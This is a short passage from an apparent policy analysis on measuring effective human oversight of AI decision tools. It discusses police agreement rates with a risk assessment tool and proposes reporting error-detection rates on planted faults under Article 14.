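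An audit that relies on explanations needs to measure more than how often people agree with the system. The EDPS reports that Spanish police officers followed a domestic violence risk assessment tool's recommendations in 95% of cases. That rate would be excellent if the officers rejected exactly the 5% of recommendations that were wrong, but alarming if they rejected 5% at random. Auditors can tell which happened only by using cases with known answers.

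Gaube and colleagues set a more demanding standard, under which oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. Detecting errors reduces harm only if the overseer can also intervene successfully. Measuring harm directly may take years, especially when serious failures are rare. Hit and false-alarm rates on planted faults are available much sooner, and a standard under Article 14 could require providers to report them for each explanation they supply.
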